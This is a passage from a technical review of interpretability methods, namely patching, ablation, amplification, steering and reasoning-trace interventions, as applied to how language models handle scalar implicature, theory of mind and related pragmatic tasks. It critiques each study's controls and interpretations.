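Laubrock copied fine-tuned states into the pretrained models separately for the tokens of the statement and for the tokens after it, which only asked for a one-word answer. In OLMo 2, the copied states transferred these shares of the improvement:

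| Layer | Statement | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The improvement appears mainly in the statement's tokens at layer 12 and has moved to the tokens after it by layer 16. In Apertus, the statement tokens never transferred more than 23%, while the later tokens transferred 96% by layer 10. The same kind of training improved the same judgement at different places in the two models. Patching only layer 16 would not have revealed this, because by then the later tokens have collected whatever the statement tokens contained. Laubrock therefore says that such a patch shows where the difference is at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

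On another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, some hybrids had a sensitivity outside the range between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions. For textbook summaries, Apertus had a sensitivity of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after, but a hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers below pretrained ones scored −0.50. The patched Knobe gaps that fell below their pretrained values may be a milder example of this effect.

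### Why did training produce the change?

Raimondi and colleagues attribute the Knobe effect to fine-tuning that rewards answers that match human preferences. Their experiment compares a model before and after all of its fine-tuning, so it can't isolate the stage or examples responsible. Patching can locate a place where the difference between the two models can be undone, but explaining why training produced that difference requires changing the training.

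Laubrock did this for the authorship task. He fine-tuned OLMo 2 several times on the same 20,000 conversations and added about 2,000 authorship judgements of news texts, with either correct or random labels. On newspaper articles from a different source, sensitivity was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random ones. On short chat messages, correct labels lowered sensitivity to −0.58, compared with −0.21 for random labels, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat in the same way. The labels therefore caused the change, including the new errors.

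Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official fine-tuning had caused on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, so the origin of that decline is still unknown. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the Knobe effect by fine-tuning one pretrained model with and without examples that assign blame, and testing whether the asymmetry appears only with those examples.

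## Disabling, amplifying and steering parts of a model

A researcher can switch off a component of the model, multiply its output or add a chosen direction to the hidden states, then measure how the answer changes. Unlike activation patching, these interventions don't need a second run to supply the hidden state.

### What each method tests

Let c be the vector that a component, such as one attention head, adds to the hidden state h on a given prompt.

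- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with zero: c_new = 0
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over many prompts: c_new = c̄
- **Amplification** multiplies it by a number greater than one: c_new = αc
- **Steering** leaves the components alone and adds a direction v to the hidden state, scaled by a strength α: h_new = h + αv

Zero ablation and mean ablation both test whether a behaviour depends on a component, but they remove different things. Suppose a head adds 5.1 nats to the preference for "drive" when the errand is a car wash and 4.9 nats when it is a gift card. Zero ablation removes about 5 nats in both cases, which could change both answers to "walk" and make the head look essential to the constraint. Mean ablation sets the head's contribution to 5.0 nats in both cases, which removes only the 0.2-nat difference between the errands.

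Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a state unlike any that occurred in training, because the head may never output zero on real text. Replacing the output with its average avoids this problem, but the result depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over car-wash and gift-card prompts keeps everything the two share, such as the topic of cars, while an average over unrelated text removes that shared information too. With either method, a component may normally contribute to the answer even if disabling it has no effect, since other components may compensate.

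Amplification tests whether more of a component's usual output would change the answer. It can help only if the component already favours the correct answer, because doubling an output that favours the wrong answer, "walk", makes the error worse.

For steering, researchers usually obtain v by subtracting the average hidden state on one set of prompts from the average on another, such as prompts without and with a hidden constraint. If a positive α moves the answer towards "drive" and a negative one moves it towards "walk", the direction can influence the answer. A random direction of the same length makes a basic control, because any large push might disrupt the model. Even a successful result leaves open whether the model uses this direction when nobody is steering it. To find out, a researcher can remove the part of the state that lies along v and see whether the preference disappears:

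h_new = h − ((v·h) / (v·v)) v

### Units that respond to other people's beliefs

A listener who hears "some students passed" will conclude "not all" only if the speaker seems to know all the results. Pragmatic inference therefore seems to draw on *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use the same internal parts for both. Accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68 across 48 models, but general ability could produce that correlation, so the researchers then used ablation.

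The method comes from neuroscience. To find the brain regions involved in theory of mind, researchers compare brain activity while people read stories that require it and similar stories that don't. They call the two sets of stories together a *localiser*. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The reader has to say where Tom will look first. In a control story, a bus timetable has gone out of date, and the reader has to say what the old printed copy shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the target story requires the reader to reason about a person's false belief.

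Tsvilodub and colleagues took four sets of stories from brain-imaging studies. The sets cover beliefs and desires, irony and deceit, strategic games, and moral responsibility. They had GPT-5 write 100 new examples of each type of story, 1,400 in all, and used them as follows:

1. Run the model on each story and record the hidden states at the last token before the answer.
2. Treat each number in the hidden state at each layer as a *unit*, and use a t-test to compare its values on target and control stories.
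3. Select the units that differ significantly, up to 1% of the total, starting with the largest differences in either direction.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model on theory-of-mind tasks, pragmatic tasks and general language tests.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so 1% is about 1,300 units. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied eight versions of the localiser to 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The pragmatic tasks included scalar implicature, irony, metaphor and indirect speech.

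The control was to zero an equal number of units whose values differed least between target and control stories. These units may also respond little to other text, in which case zeroing them would do less harm than zeroing a random set. A stricter control would zero units that distinguish two kinds of text unrelated to minds, such as recipes and weather reports.

### How large was the effect?

Disabling the selected units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory-of-mind tasks and by 0.30 on pragmatic ones, averaged over models and localisers. These figures are regression coefficients, not changes in the proportion of questions answered correctly. On the log-odds scale that such regressions normally use, a drop of 0.30 would reduce accuracy from 70% to about 63%.

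Zeroing control units, which did not respond to the stories, also produced most of this drop. Zeroing the selected units lowered performance by only 0.06 more on theory-of-mind tasks (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11) and 0.07 more on pragmatic tasks (0.02 to 0.12). Zeroing the control units therefore lowered performance on pragmatic tasks by about 0.23, roughly three quarters of the full effect. Starting from 70%, the extra drop of 0.07 is about 1.5 percentage points.

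Setting units to zero may explain much of this damage. It removes everything that earlier layers wrote to a unit, including any part that is the same for every prompt. Mean ablation, which keeps that constant part, would show how much of the damage remains.

The results also depend heavily on which stories were used to select the units. In this table, "strict" means a unit was selected only if it separated every type of target story from every type of control story.

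| Stories used to select units | Drop on pragmatic tasks | Extra drop beyond control: pragmatic | Extra drop beyond control: theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic games | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires (strict) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four sets | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Irony and deceit | 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Beliefs, desires, irony and deceit (strict) | 0.21 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
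| Irony and deceit (strict) | 0.16 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

Without the game stories, the extra drop averages about 0.01 over the other seven rows for both kinds of task. The irony and deceit stories are the closest to pragmatic inference, yet the units selected using them did no more harm than the control units, and under the strict rule they did less harm on pragmatic tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this localiser's failure puzzling.

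Some of the units selected with the game stories may encode a grammatical difference between the target and control versions. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch records her offer as 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The two versions share this text and differ only in the sentence the model has to complete, "Ben evidently believes that" or "Ben will now have". Sharing the text removes many irrelevant differences, but the experimenters record the hidden state at the end of the unfinished sentence, where the first version calls for a clause and the second for a sum of money. The game stories were also the only localiser whose units clearly lowered scores on the general language tests, by 0.36.

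Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted that the ablation would leave general language ability intact. The average drop on those tests was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes both no drop and a drop as large as the one on pragmatic tasks. They also tested 13 of the models on *entity tracking*, such as keeping track of which box contains what. Disabling the units from the game stories or the belief stories hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt the theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks. Stories about moved keys and altered offers require this kind of tracking, so the shared units may track entities rather than represent anyone's mind.

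Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their results as "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share mechanisms and note that this kind of ablation gives only a coarse picture. Even "suggestive" may be slightly generous, because so much of the effect depends on one set of stories.

### Neurons that respond to content or structure

Smaller edits can give a more specific localiser. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used them to study everyday predictions in people and 46 language models. In one example, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say where Chicago is now. The answer is still north. Replacing Chicago with a painting doesn't change the problem's structure or answer, but people do worse on that version.

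Studdiford and Lupyan located neurons that respond more to changes in content and others that respond more to changes in structure. They then perturbed each group and measured how closely the models' answers still resembled people's. The models encoded both kinds of information, but the content-sensitive neurons contributed disproportionately to the resemblance.

Comparing two groups of responsive neurons is fairer than comparing responsive neurons with unresponsive ones, because both groups are likely to contribute to something the model does. However, the outcome measured is resemblance to people, who answered only 71% of the questions correctly. A perturbation could reduce this resemblance either by making a model worse or by correcting errors it shares with people. The finding is therefore evidence about why models make human-like mistakes, but it does not identify the neurons that produce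 correct answers.

### Layers that lower accuracy

If part of a model contributes to its errors, disabling that part should improve its answers. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (*PRAGWORLD*, AAAI 2026) looked for layers where disabling improved the answers, then trained models to rely on those layers less.

Their test consists of conversations, each followed by a yes-or-no question, and slightly edited versions of the same conversations. Some edits swap two objects or change a number. Others rely on scalar implicature, such as changing "All grapefruits are in the playroom" to "Some grapefruits are in the playroom", which is scored as meaning that not all of them are. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. On the handwritten set, the best of ten models got credit for 49% of the conversations.

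Vashistha and colleagues used two interventions. With *direct effect patching*, they copied hidden states from the edited conversation into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much the probability of the edited version's answer rose. They used this on individual conversations to see where an edit takes effect. In one, patches up to layer 16 barely affected a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but its confidence changed sharply at layer 17.

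The labels "useful" and "harmful" come from the other intervention, zero ablation of one layer's MLP block at a time. If A₀ is the model's normal accuracy and A(l) is its accuracy with the MLP block in layer l disabled, then

- layer l is useful if A(l) < A₀
- layer l is harmful if A(l) > A₀

In Phi-3.5-mini, the useful layers included 2, 9 and 16, while layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 were harmful. The harmful layers were most harmful in conversations where an edit had changed a logical connective, for example from "apples and oranges" to "apples or oranges".

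Vashistha and colleagues suggest that harmful layers contain misleading signals or shortcuts, but a layer counts as "harmful" if disabling it produces even one more correct answer. A layer could meet that definition just by affecting how readily the model answers "no". On the handwritten set, Phi-3.5-mini got 86% of the questions right when the answer was "no" but only 66% when it was "yes". Disabling a layer that pushes every answer towards "no" could therefore raise accuracy even if that layer has nothing to do with understanding the conversation.

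One could check this on their larger, machine-generated set, where the accuracy imbalance is reversed. Phi-3.5-mini got 70% of the "no" questions and 91% of the "yes" questions right. A layer that only pushes answers towards "no" should look harmful on the first set and useful on the second, while a layer that contains a misleading shortcut should look harmful on both.

### Training against the harmful layers

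To suppress the harmful layers, Vashistha and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini with an added penalty on the size of their MLP outputs:

loss = next-token loss + β × (average of |m(l)|² over the chosen layers)

Here m(l) is the output of the MLP block in layer l. They set β to 0.001 and applied the penalty to layers 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31. The penalty is similar to zero ablation but gentler, because it shrinks the outputs gradually and the rest of the model can adapt during training. They also tried a second method on Qwen2.5 7B, which strengthens useful layers. It attaches a small classifier to the MLP output of each useful layer and rewards the model when these classifiers predict the right answer.

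The paper charts the resulting accuracies but gives no figures for the gains in its main text. The chart compares models trained with the penalty to the original models. Ordinary fine-tuning also helps, so the gains are hard to attribute to the penalty. Fine-tuning on the machine-generated conversations without any penalty raised the share of handwritten conversations that earned credit from 49.0% to 52.0% in Phi-3.5-mini and from 37.8% to 55.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. To show that the penalty itself helps, models trained with it would have to outperform models given the same fine-tuning without it.

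After training with the second method, disabling any layer of Qwen2.5 7B lowered its accuracy, even if that layer had been labelled harmful. This could mean that the layers now work together better. But a more accurate model also has more correct answers that disabling a layer can turn wrong, so some layers would probably have stopped being labelled harmful after any successful training.

### Strengthening components that are usually right

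A researcher can also strengthen the parts of a model that get the answer right, instead of suppressing the parts that cause errors. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this for closing brackets in computer code, and they also tested arithmetic. Neither is a pragmatic task, but their work offers the clearest demonstration of amplification and a possible explanation for other errors.

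Their prompts break off partway through a line of Python code, such as

print(str(str(str(123

The model has to add exactly four closing brackets. Each correct ending, from one bracket to four, is a single token, so the model makes one choice among four tokens. All seven models tested, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were perfect when one or two brackets were needed. Most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

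Rai and colleagues then tested how accurately each attention head and MLP neuron predicts the right ending by itself. They converted each component's output at the last token into scores for the four endings, as the logit lens does for whole hidden states, and checked whether the right ending scored highest. Most of the accurate components were accurate for only one number of brackets, but a few generalised to others. In CodeLlama 7B, one head in layer 30 scored the right ending highest almost every time for all four endings, while the model as a whole averaged 96%.

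They conclude that errors occur when faulty components outweigh sound ones. To give the sound components more weight, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. They used the same heads and factor for any number of brackets. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten of the 1,200 heads raised accuracy with three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Amplifying up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all four versions, except GPT-2 Small with four brackets.

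Answers that needed one, two or three brackets stayed correct or improved under amplification, so the amplified heads can't simply make one ending, such as four brackets, more likely in every case. Amplification also did little damage to scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test. With 20 heads amplified, scores changed from 30.5% to 29.9% for CodeLlama, from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 10.4% to 11.0% for Pythia 6.9B.

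The test prompts differ from those used to rank the heads only in the number the code prints. Real programs vary far more, so a head that is perfect on this template may be unreliable elsewhere. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

The gains in arithmetic were smaller and less consistent. Rai and colleagues amplified 30 heads on problems with one operation and two whole numbers up to 500. The figures show the percentage of correct answers before and after amplification.

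| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 19.7 → 23.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4 → 31.7 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 14.4 → 34.7 | 19.9 → 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3 → 84.3 | 87.9 → 88.0 | 74.1 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 79.9 |

The often-quoted gain of about 20 percentage points is the largest of the twelve results. Seven are 2.5 points or less, and in GPT-2 XL three of the four operations did not improve. Amplification can only help where some heads already favour the right answer.

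### Does amplification show interference?

Rai and colleagues assume that the model's final scores are roughly the sum of its components' contributions. If so, when a head favours the right ending but the model still gets it wrong, the other components together must favour a wrong ending. It is unclear whether their combined effect comes from identifiable faulty components or from something more diffuse, such as a slight bias towards common endings across the whole network.

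Amplification alone can't show whether an error comes from a few components or from many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound heads add 2 nats in favour of the right ending. In one model, three faulty heads subtract 1 nat each. In another, a thousand components subtract 0.003 nats each. Both models total −1 nat, and doubling the sound heads' contribution raises both to +1. Disabling the worst three components would correct the first model but leave the second almost unchanged.

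The study's other measurements support the diffuse version. Rai and colleagues found almost no components that promote an ending only when it is correct. Most components raise the scores of both right and wrong endings, and the answer depends on the balance among many of them.

They also found that a head's importance to a task is a poor guide to whether amplifying it will help. They used activation patching to find heads that the task depends on, including some that affect the answer only indirectly, through later layers. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was about 100% with its ten most reliable heads amplified, but amplifying five of the indirect heads as well cut it to 4%. Later layers depend on an intermediate signal being a certain size, so a stronger one can disrupt them even when it is correct.

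The interference account is consistent with the distance sweeps by Li, Zhang and colleagues, in which the need to bring the car usually didn't outweigh the short distance. The sweeps changed only the prompt, so they can't show whether different heads carry the two influences.

Rai and colleagues' method could test this on the pairs in which changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint. A researcher would look for heads that favour the right action in both versions, because a head that always favours the more cautious action would be right in only one. The researcher would then amplify those heads on other families of constraints, such as the car wash, and check that the model still recommends walking to buy the gift card. If no head favours the right action in both versions, the model may lack a reliable component to amplify, or the relevant heads may act only through later layers.

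### Steering "some" towards "not all"

Among these studies, *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) deals most directly with scalar implicature. Some words suggest much more strongly than others that a stronger word does not apply. Most people who hear "some" infer "not all", but few who hear that someone is intelligent infer that the person is not brilliant. Cho asks whether language models encode this variation, which linguists call *scalar diversity*.

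The dataset contains 121 pairs of a weaker and a stronger word, taken from four studies of human judgements. Cho sorted the pairs into five grades, from A, which has the strongest implicatures (including some–all and cheap–free), to E, which has the weakest (including intelligent–brilliant and small–tiny). GPT-4o then wrote 100 sets of three sentences for each pair. The *anchor* contains the weaker word, as in "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun." The *logical* sentence replaces "some" with "all", and the *pragmatic* sentence replaces it with "not all".

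Cho ran four open-weight models (Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo) on the sentences, extracted hidden states from several layers and joined them into one vector per sentence. Cho then subtracted the logical vectors from the pragmatic ones, using three sets per word pair, to get a single "pragmatic direction", and added this direction to the anchor's vector. If the shifted anchor had a higher cosine similarity to the pragmatic sentence than to the logical one, Cho counted it as a pragmatic interpretation.

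Few anchors counted as pragmatic before the shift. When all word pairs received the same strong shift, the share of pragmatic anchors rose by more than 80 percentage points in every model.

This differs from ordinary steering because Cho shifted the vectors after extracting them. No later layer processed the shifted vectors, and the model never gave an answer. The experiment therefore measures where vectors lie relative to each other and can't show that the direction affects the model.

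### Why the similarity had to rise

Let a, p and l be the vectors for the anchor, pragmatic and logical sentences. If p and l have the same length, a vector is more similar to p than to l exactly when its product with (p − l) is positive. In the simplest case, where the direction comes from the same set of sentences, v equals p − l. Adding it to the anchor gives

(a + αv)·(p − l) = a·(p − l) + α|p − l|²

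The last term is positive for any positive α, whatever a is, so it would raise the total even if a were a random vector. If a·(p − l) starts at −3 and |p − l|² is 4, setting α to 0.5 raises the total to −1, and setting it to 1 raises the total to +1, which makes the anchor count as pragmatic.

Cho used one direction for all the word pairs, which makes the rise slightly less automatic. The rise for each pair is αv·(p − l), which is positive as long as the pair's difference, p − l, points broadly the same way as the shared direction, v. This is very likely, because Cho's instructions to GPT-4o required every pragmatic sentence to contain a negation. The shared direction may therefore largely represent the word "not".

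The comparison sentence, "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun", is also a problem because it is stronger than the literal reading of the anchor, which only allows that all of them do. There is no particular reason to expect a model that interprets "some" literally to place it near "all". The anchors may have started closer to the logical sentences because "some pets" and "all pets" differ by one word and neither contains a negation.

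### Where the graded pattern comes from

Cho's main claim is that the models encode graded sensitivity that steering can recover. The evidence is a comparison of two conditions. Uniform steering applied the same strength to every word pair, while graded steering applied the greatest strength to grade A pairs and the least to grade E pairs. Cho then correlated the pairs' scores before and after steering. The correlations were near zero with uniform steering and 0.27 to 0.39 with graded steering.

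The changes within each grade suggest a simpler explanation. The table shows the average rise in the share of anchors counted as pragmatic, where 1 would mean a rise from none to all.

| Model | Uniform: grade A | Uniform: grade E | Graded: grade A | Graded: grade E | Correlation, uniform | Correlation, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
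| Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| OLMo | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.005 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

With equal strengths, grade E moved slightly more than grade A in all four models, the opposite of the human pattern. The expected order appeared only when Cho gave grade E a lower strength. The gradient from A to E therefore comes from the strengths Cho assigned, which came from human judgements.

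The correlations are harder to interpret because they compare scores before steering with scores after it, not with human grades. A weak push changes a pair's score only slightly, which by itself tends to preserve some of the original order. Uniform steering was strong enough to turn nearly every anchor pragmatic, which left little variation to correlate. Assigning the same five strengths to the grades at random would show whether the match with human grades matters. If the correlations stayed near 0.3 or 0.4, they would reflect the weaker pushes and not sensitivity to the words.

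Cho could still test for graded sensitivity with the same vectors by gradually raising the steering strength for every pair and recording the value at which each one switches from logical to pragmatic. If some–all switched at a lower strength than intelligent–brilliant, and the order across all 121 pairs matched human judgements, the order would have to come from the vectors, since every pair received the same treatment. But the order could reflect how similar the sentences are in wording, so it would not show that the model interprets the words differently.

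### Testing the model's answers

Cho acknowledges that similarity between representations may not reflect how a model interprets a sentence when someone uses it. A test on actual answers would add the direction to the hidden states while the model reads "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun". The model would then answer a question such as "Does the speaker mean that not all pets do?", and the outcome would be the log-probability gap between "yes" and "no". Adding the direction tends to raise the similarity score by construction, but it may not raise this gap, because later layers might not use the direction or might respond to it in an unrelated way.

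Asking the reverse question as well, "Does the speaker mean that all pets do?", would show whether a direction only makes the model say "yes" more often. A direction that strengthens the pragmatic reading should make "yes" more likely for the first question and less likely for the reverse one.

To test whether the word "not" explains the effect, the researcher could build a second direction from sentences that have no scale of weaker and stronger words, such as "The door is not locked" minus "The door is locked". If this direction changed the answers just as much, Cho's direction would probably represent negation in general.

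The graded claim would need the same strength for all 121 pairs and a comparison of the resulting changes in nats with human judgements.

Finally, the speaker could cancel the implicature: "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun, and in fact all of them do." If steering made the model answer that the speaker still means "not all", the direction would be overriding what the sentence says and introducing a new error.

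## Cutting and editing the written reasoning

A reasoning model's trace is a mediator between the prompt and the answer, as a hidden state is, but it is made of words that a researcher can read and rewrite. There are three common ways to intervene on it:

- vary its length, by switching thinking off or capping the number of tokens
- cut a finished trace partway through and make the model answer at once
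- insert or replace a passage and check whether the answer changes to match

These experiments can be run without access to hidden states, but they require control over the trace, which most companies don't give users of their closed models.

### Thinking and the meaning of "some"

Kou and colleagues used all three methods on scalar implicatures. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model is asked whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers do. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" is the literal one. Each model answered with thinking off and again with thinking on, at any length up to 8,192 tokens. If a model's thinking could not be turned off, the researchers gave it an empty trace or compared its lowest and highest thinking settings.

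The table shows how thinking changed the share of pragmatic answers, in percentage points. The last column shows the change in accuracy on indirect answers.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
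| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Thinking made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some" or "or" significantly more literally. A model counted if its pragmatic readings fell significantly for either word, but only about two of the 40 would meet that criterion by chance. The basic test had only 26 to 33 items per word. With 300 items per word, Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings fell by 37.7 points for both words.

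The effect is narrower than Kou and colleagues predicted. Their preregistered test pooled the two words with modal verbs, and in Qwen3-14B the pooled reading moved by only 0.5 points. Of the other ten open models, four became more pragmatic, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only when the options were "yes" and "no".

### A literal reading or a habit of saying "no"?

"Yes" is always the pragmatic answer in these items, so a model that says "no" more often after thinking would look more literal even if it still interpreted "some" the same way. Kou and colleagues ran three checks for this.

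In one test, the speaker's sentence was removed to measure how often the model still said "yes". GPT-5's rate rose by 26.9 points with more thinking. A growing tendency to say "yes" would make the model look more pragmatic, so it can't explain why GPT-5 became more literal.

They also reworded the question to ask whether the second statement was still left open, which makes "no" the pragmatic answer. This check explains some of the exceptions. In Mistral's Magistral-Small, thinking had seemed to strengthen the pragmatic reading, but on the reworded question it cut pragmatic answers by 52.9 points. Thinking had mostly made the model answer "yes" more often, which also explains much of the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

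The check also weakens the result for Qwen3-8B, the model with the most detailed data. On the reworded question, thinking raised its pragmatic answers by 22.7 points. Thinking therefore moved the model towards "no" whether "no" was the literal or the pragmatic answer. Averaging the changes on the two questions cancels any drift towards "no" that is equal on both, and leaves a literal shift of less than 10 points. That average is rough, because the rate of pragmatic answers on the reworded question started near zero and had almost no room to fall. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B became more literal on both versions of the question, so the evidence of a literal shift is stronger for them.

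The last check replaced "yes" and "no" with three options: the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Thinking still made Qwen3-8B more literal, by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or", and 21 of 24 models shifted the same way on at least one word. However, with this prompt the model has to judge whether the second statement follows if the first is true, which is a question about logic. The literal answer is the logically correct one, so a shift towards it may show only that thinking helps with logic. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the question changes and treat the result only as a check on answer bias.

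### Cutting the trace

To find out when the preferred reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut finished traces after a set number of tokens and forced the model to answer. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" was 35.8% with an empty trace, rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. They call this pattern "entertain, then cancel".

The later fall appears in almost every model tested, but the early rise is less common. In Qwen3-32B, the pragmatic reading was 17.2 points below its starting value after 128 tokens and 56.7 points below it at the end. In Skywork-OR1, it fell within the first 32 tokens and then stayed level. In Qwen3.5-9B, it followed the full pattern, rising from 35.9% to 57.1% after 32 tokens and falling to 0.0% by the end, but this result excludes 1,163 of the model's 1,800 traces because they gave an invalid answer at some cut.

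The early rise may come from the model restating the question, rather than from settling on "not all" and later abandoning that reading. The traces that Kou and colleagues print begin with such a restatement, so a trace cut off early may contain little else. Repeating "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" could make "yes" more likely before the model has begun to reason about it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the first 128 tokens with a plain restatement of the question. If the pragmatic reading still rose to about 52%, the early reasoning would not be responsible for the rise.

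Kou and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B answered pragmatically at an early cut and literally at the end in 67.4% of its traces for "some". This figure is generous, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough. If a model had a fixed, independent 10% chance of answering pragmatically at each of eight cuts, about 57% of its traces would include at least one pragmatic answer (1 − 0.9^8). The average curve is better evidence of a change over the course of the trace.

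The wording of the traces did not show where the change happened. Kou and colleagues had expected words like "technically" to come just before it, but such words did so in only 20.6% of the traces that changed. They also appeared in 39.1% of the traces that didn't change.

The paper describes the cuts as an intervention on the text, not a way to read a hidden interpretation, and says that neither the cuts nor the comparison of training stages "identifies a mechanism". The same curve could appear whether the model weighs both readings internally throughout or forms a literal reading only as it writes about logic.

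### Changing how the trace begins

In a smaller experiment, Kou and colleagues began each trace with one of three fixed sentences and let the model continue. One was about what the speaker intends to convey. The other two, controls of the same length, asked for careful step-by-step reasoning or for a check of what the words strictly entail. The table shows the share of pragmatic readings of "some".

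| Model | No thinking | Ordinary thinking | Speaker's intent | Careful reasoning | Strict entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.4% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 1.3% | 44.9% | 11.5% | 5.1% |

This tests the content of the trace more directly than cutting does, because none of the three opening sentences limits how long the model can reason. In Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence about intent fully restored the pragmatic reading. In Qwen3-8B, it did only slightly better than the sentence about strict entailment, which should have had the opposite effect. With so few items, that difference could easily be noise.

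### Where thinking helps

Thinking improved inferences that depend on context. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on Circa, a set of indirect answers. In one example, someone considering a new job is asked whether they want a new challenge and replies that they have been bored at work. Thinking also helped with metaphors (10.7 points) and naturally occurring presuppositions (9.9 points). None of the 14 models tested on Circa and the presupposition set became significantly worse on either.

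Kou and colleagues relate this split to a debate about human listeners. If every implicature takes effort, more thinking should produce more implicatures of every kind. If listeners infer "not all" from "some" by default and can then cancel the inference, more thinking could remove it while still helping with indirect answers. Their results fit the second account better, at least as a description of the answers.

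Drawing fewer implicatures doesn't always mean a model has become less skilled. Kou and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on ImplicatureX, a benchmark that includes both scalar implicatures that hold and ones the speaker has cancelled. Thinking lowered accuracy from 100.0% to 65.2% when the implicatures held but raised it from 46.4% to 94.2% when they had been cancelled. Average accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.7%. Without thinking, the model accepted "not all" too readily, so a test with only uncancelled implicatures would make thinking look harmful.

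Kou and colleagues also found that longer traces did not make Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-120B better at taking account of what the speaker knows. This matters because "some" suggests "not all" only if the speaker has checked every case. A panel of annotators made this distinction in all 24 scenarios they judged. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's rate of "not all" readings was only 4.2 points higher when the speaker had checked everything. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 84.0 points at low effort and fell to 62.5 with more thinking.

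### At which training stage does the literal reading appear?

Kou and colleagues also measured the default reading that models give without thinking at successive stages of training: pretraining, *supervised fine-tuning* on example responses, *preference tuning* on pairs of better and worse responses, and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that a program can check. The table shows the share of pragmatic readings of "some".

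| Model family | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| Tülu-3 8B | not tested | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Kou and colleagues predicted that the literal reading would first appear with reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3 it appeared earlier, when the model learned from example traces, and in Tülu-3 it appeared with preference tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the pretrained OLMo-3, left the pragmatic reading at 78.2%.

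Learning from traces doesn't always have this effect either. A Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1 read "some" pragmatically 85.9% of the time, while the pretrained Qwen model it was compared with did so 41.0% of the time. The choice of training data probably matters, but each training stage changes both the data and the method, so these comparisons can't identify the cause. Laubrock's approach of retraining one model with a single set of labels changed would be more informative. For "some", a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on traces that check strict entailment and another on traces that consider the speaker's intent.

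### Answering from the early trace

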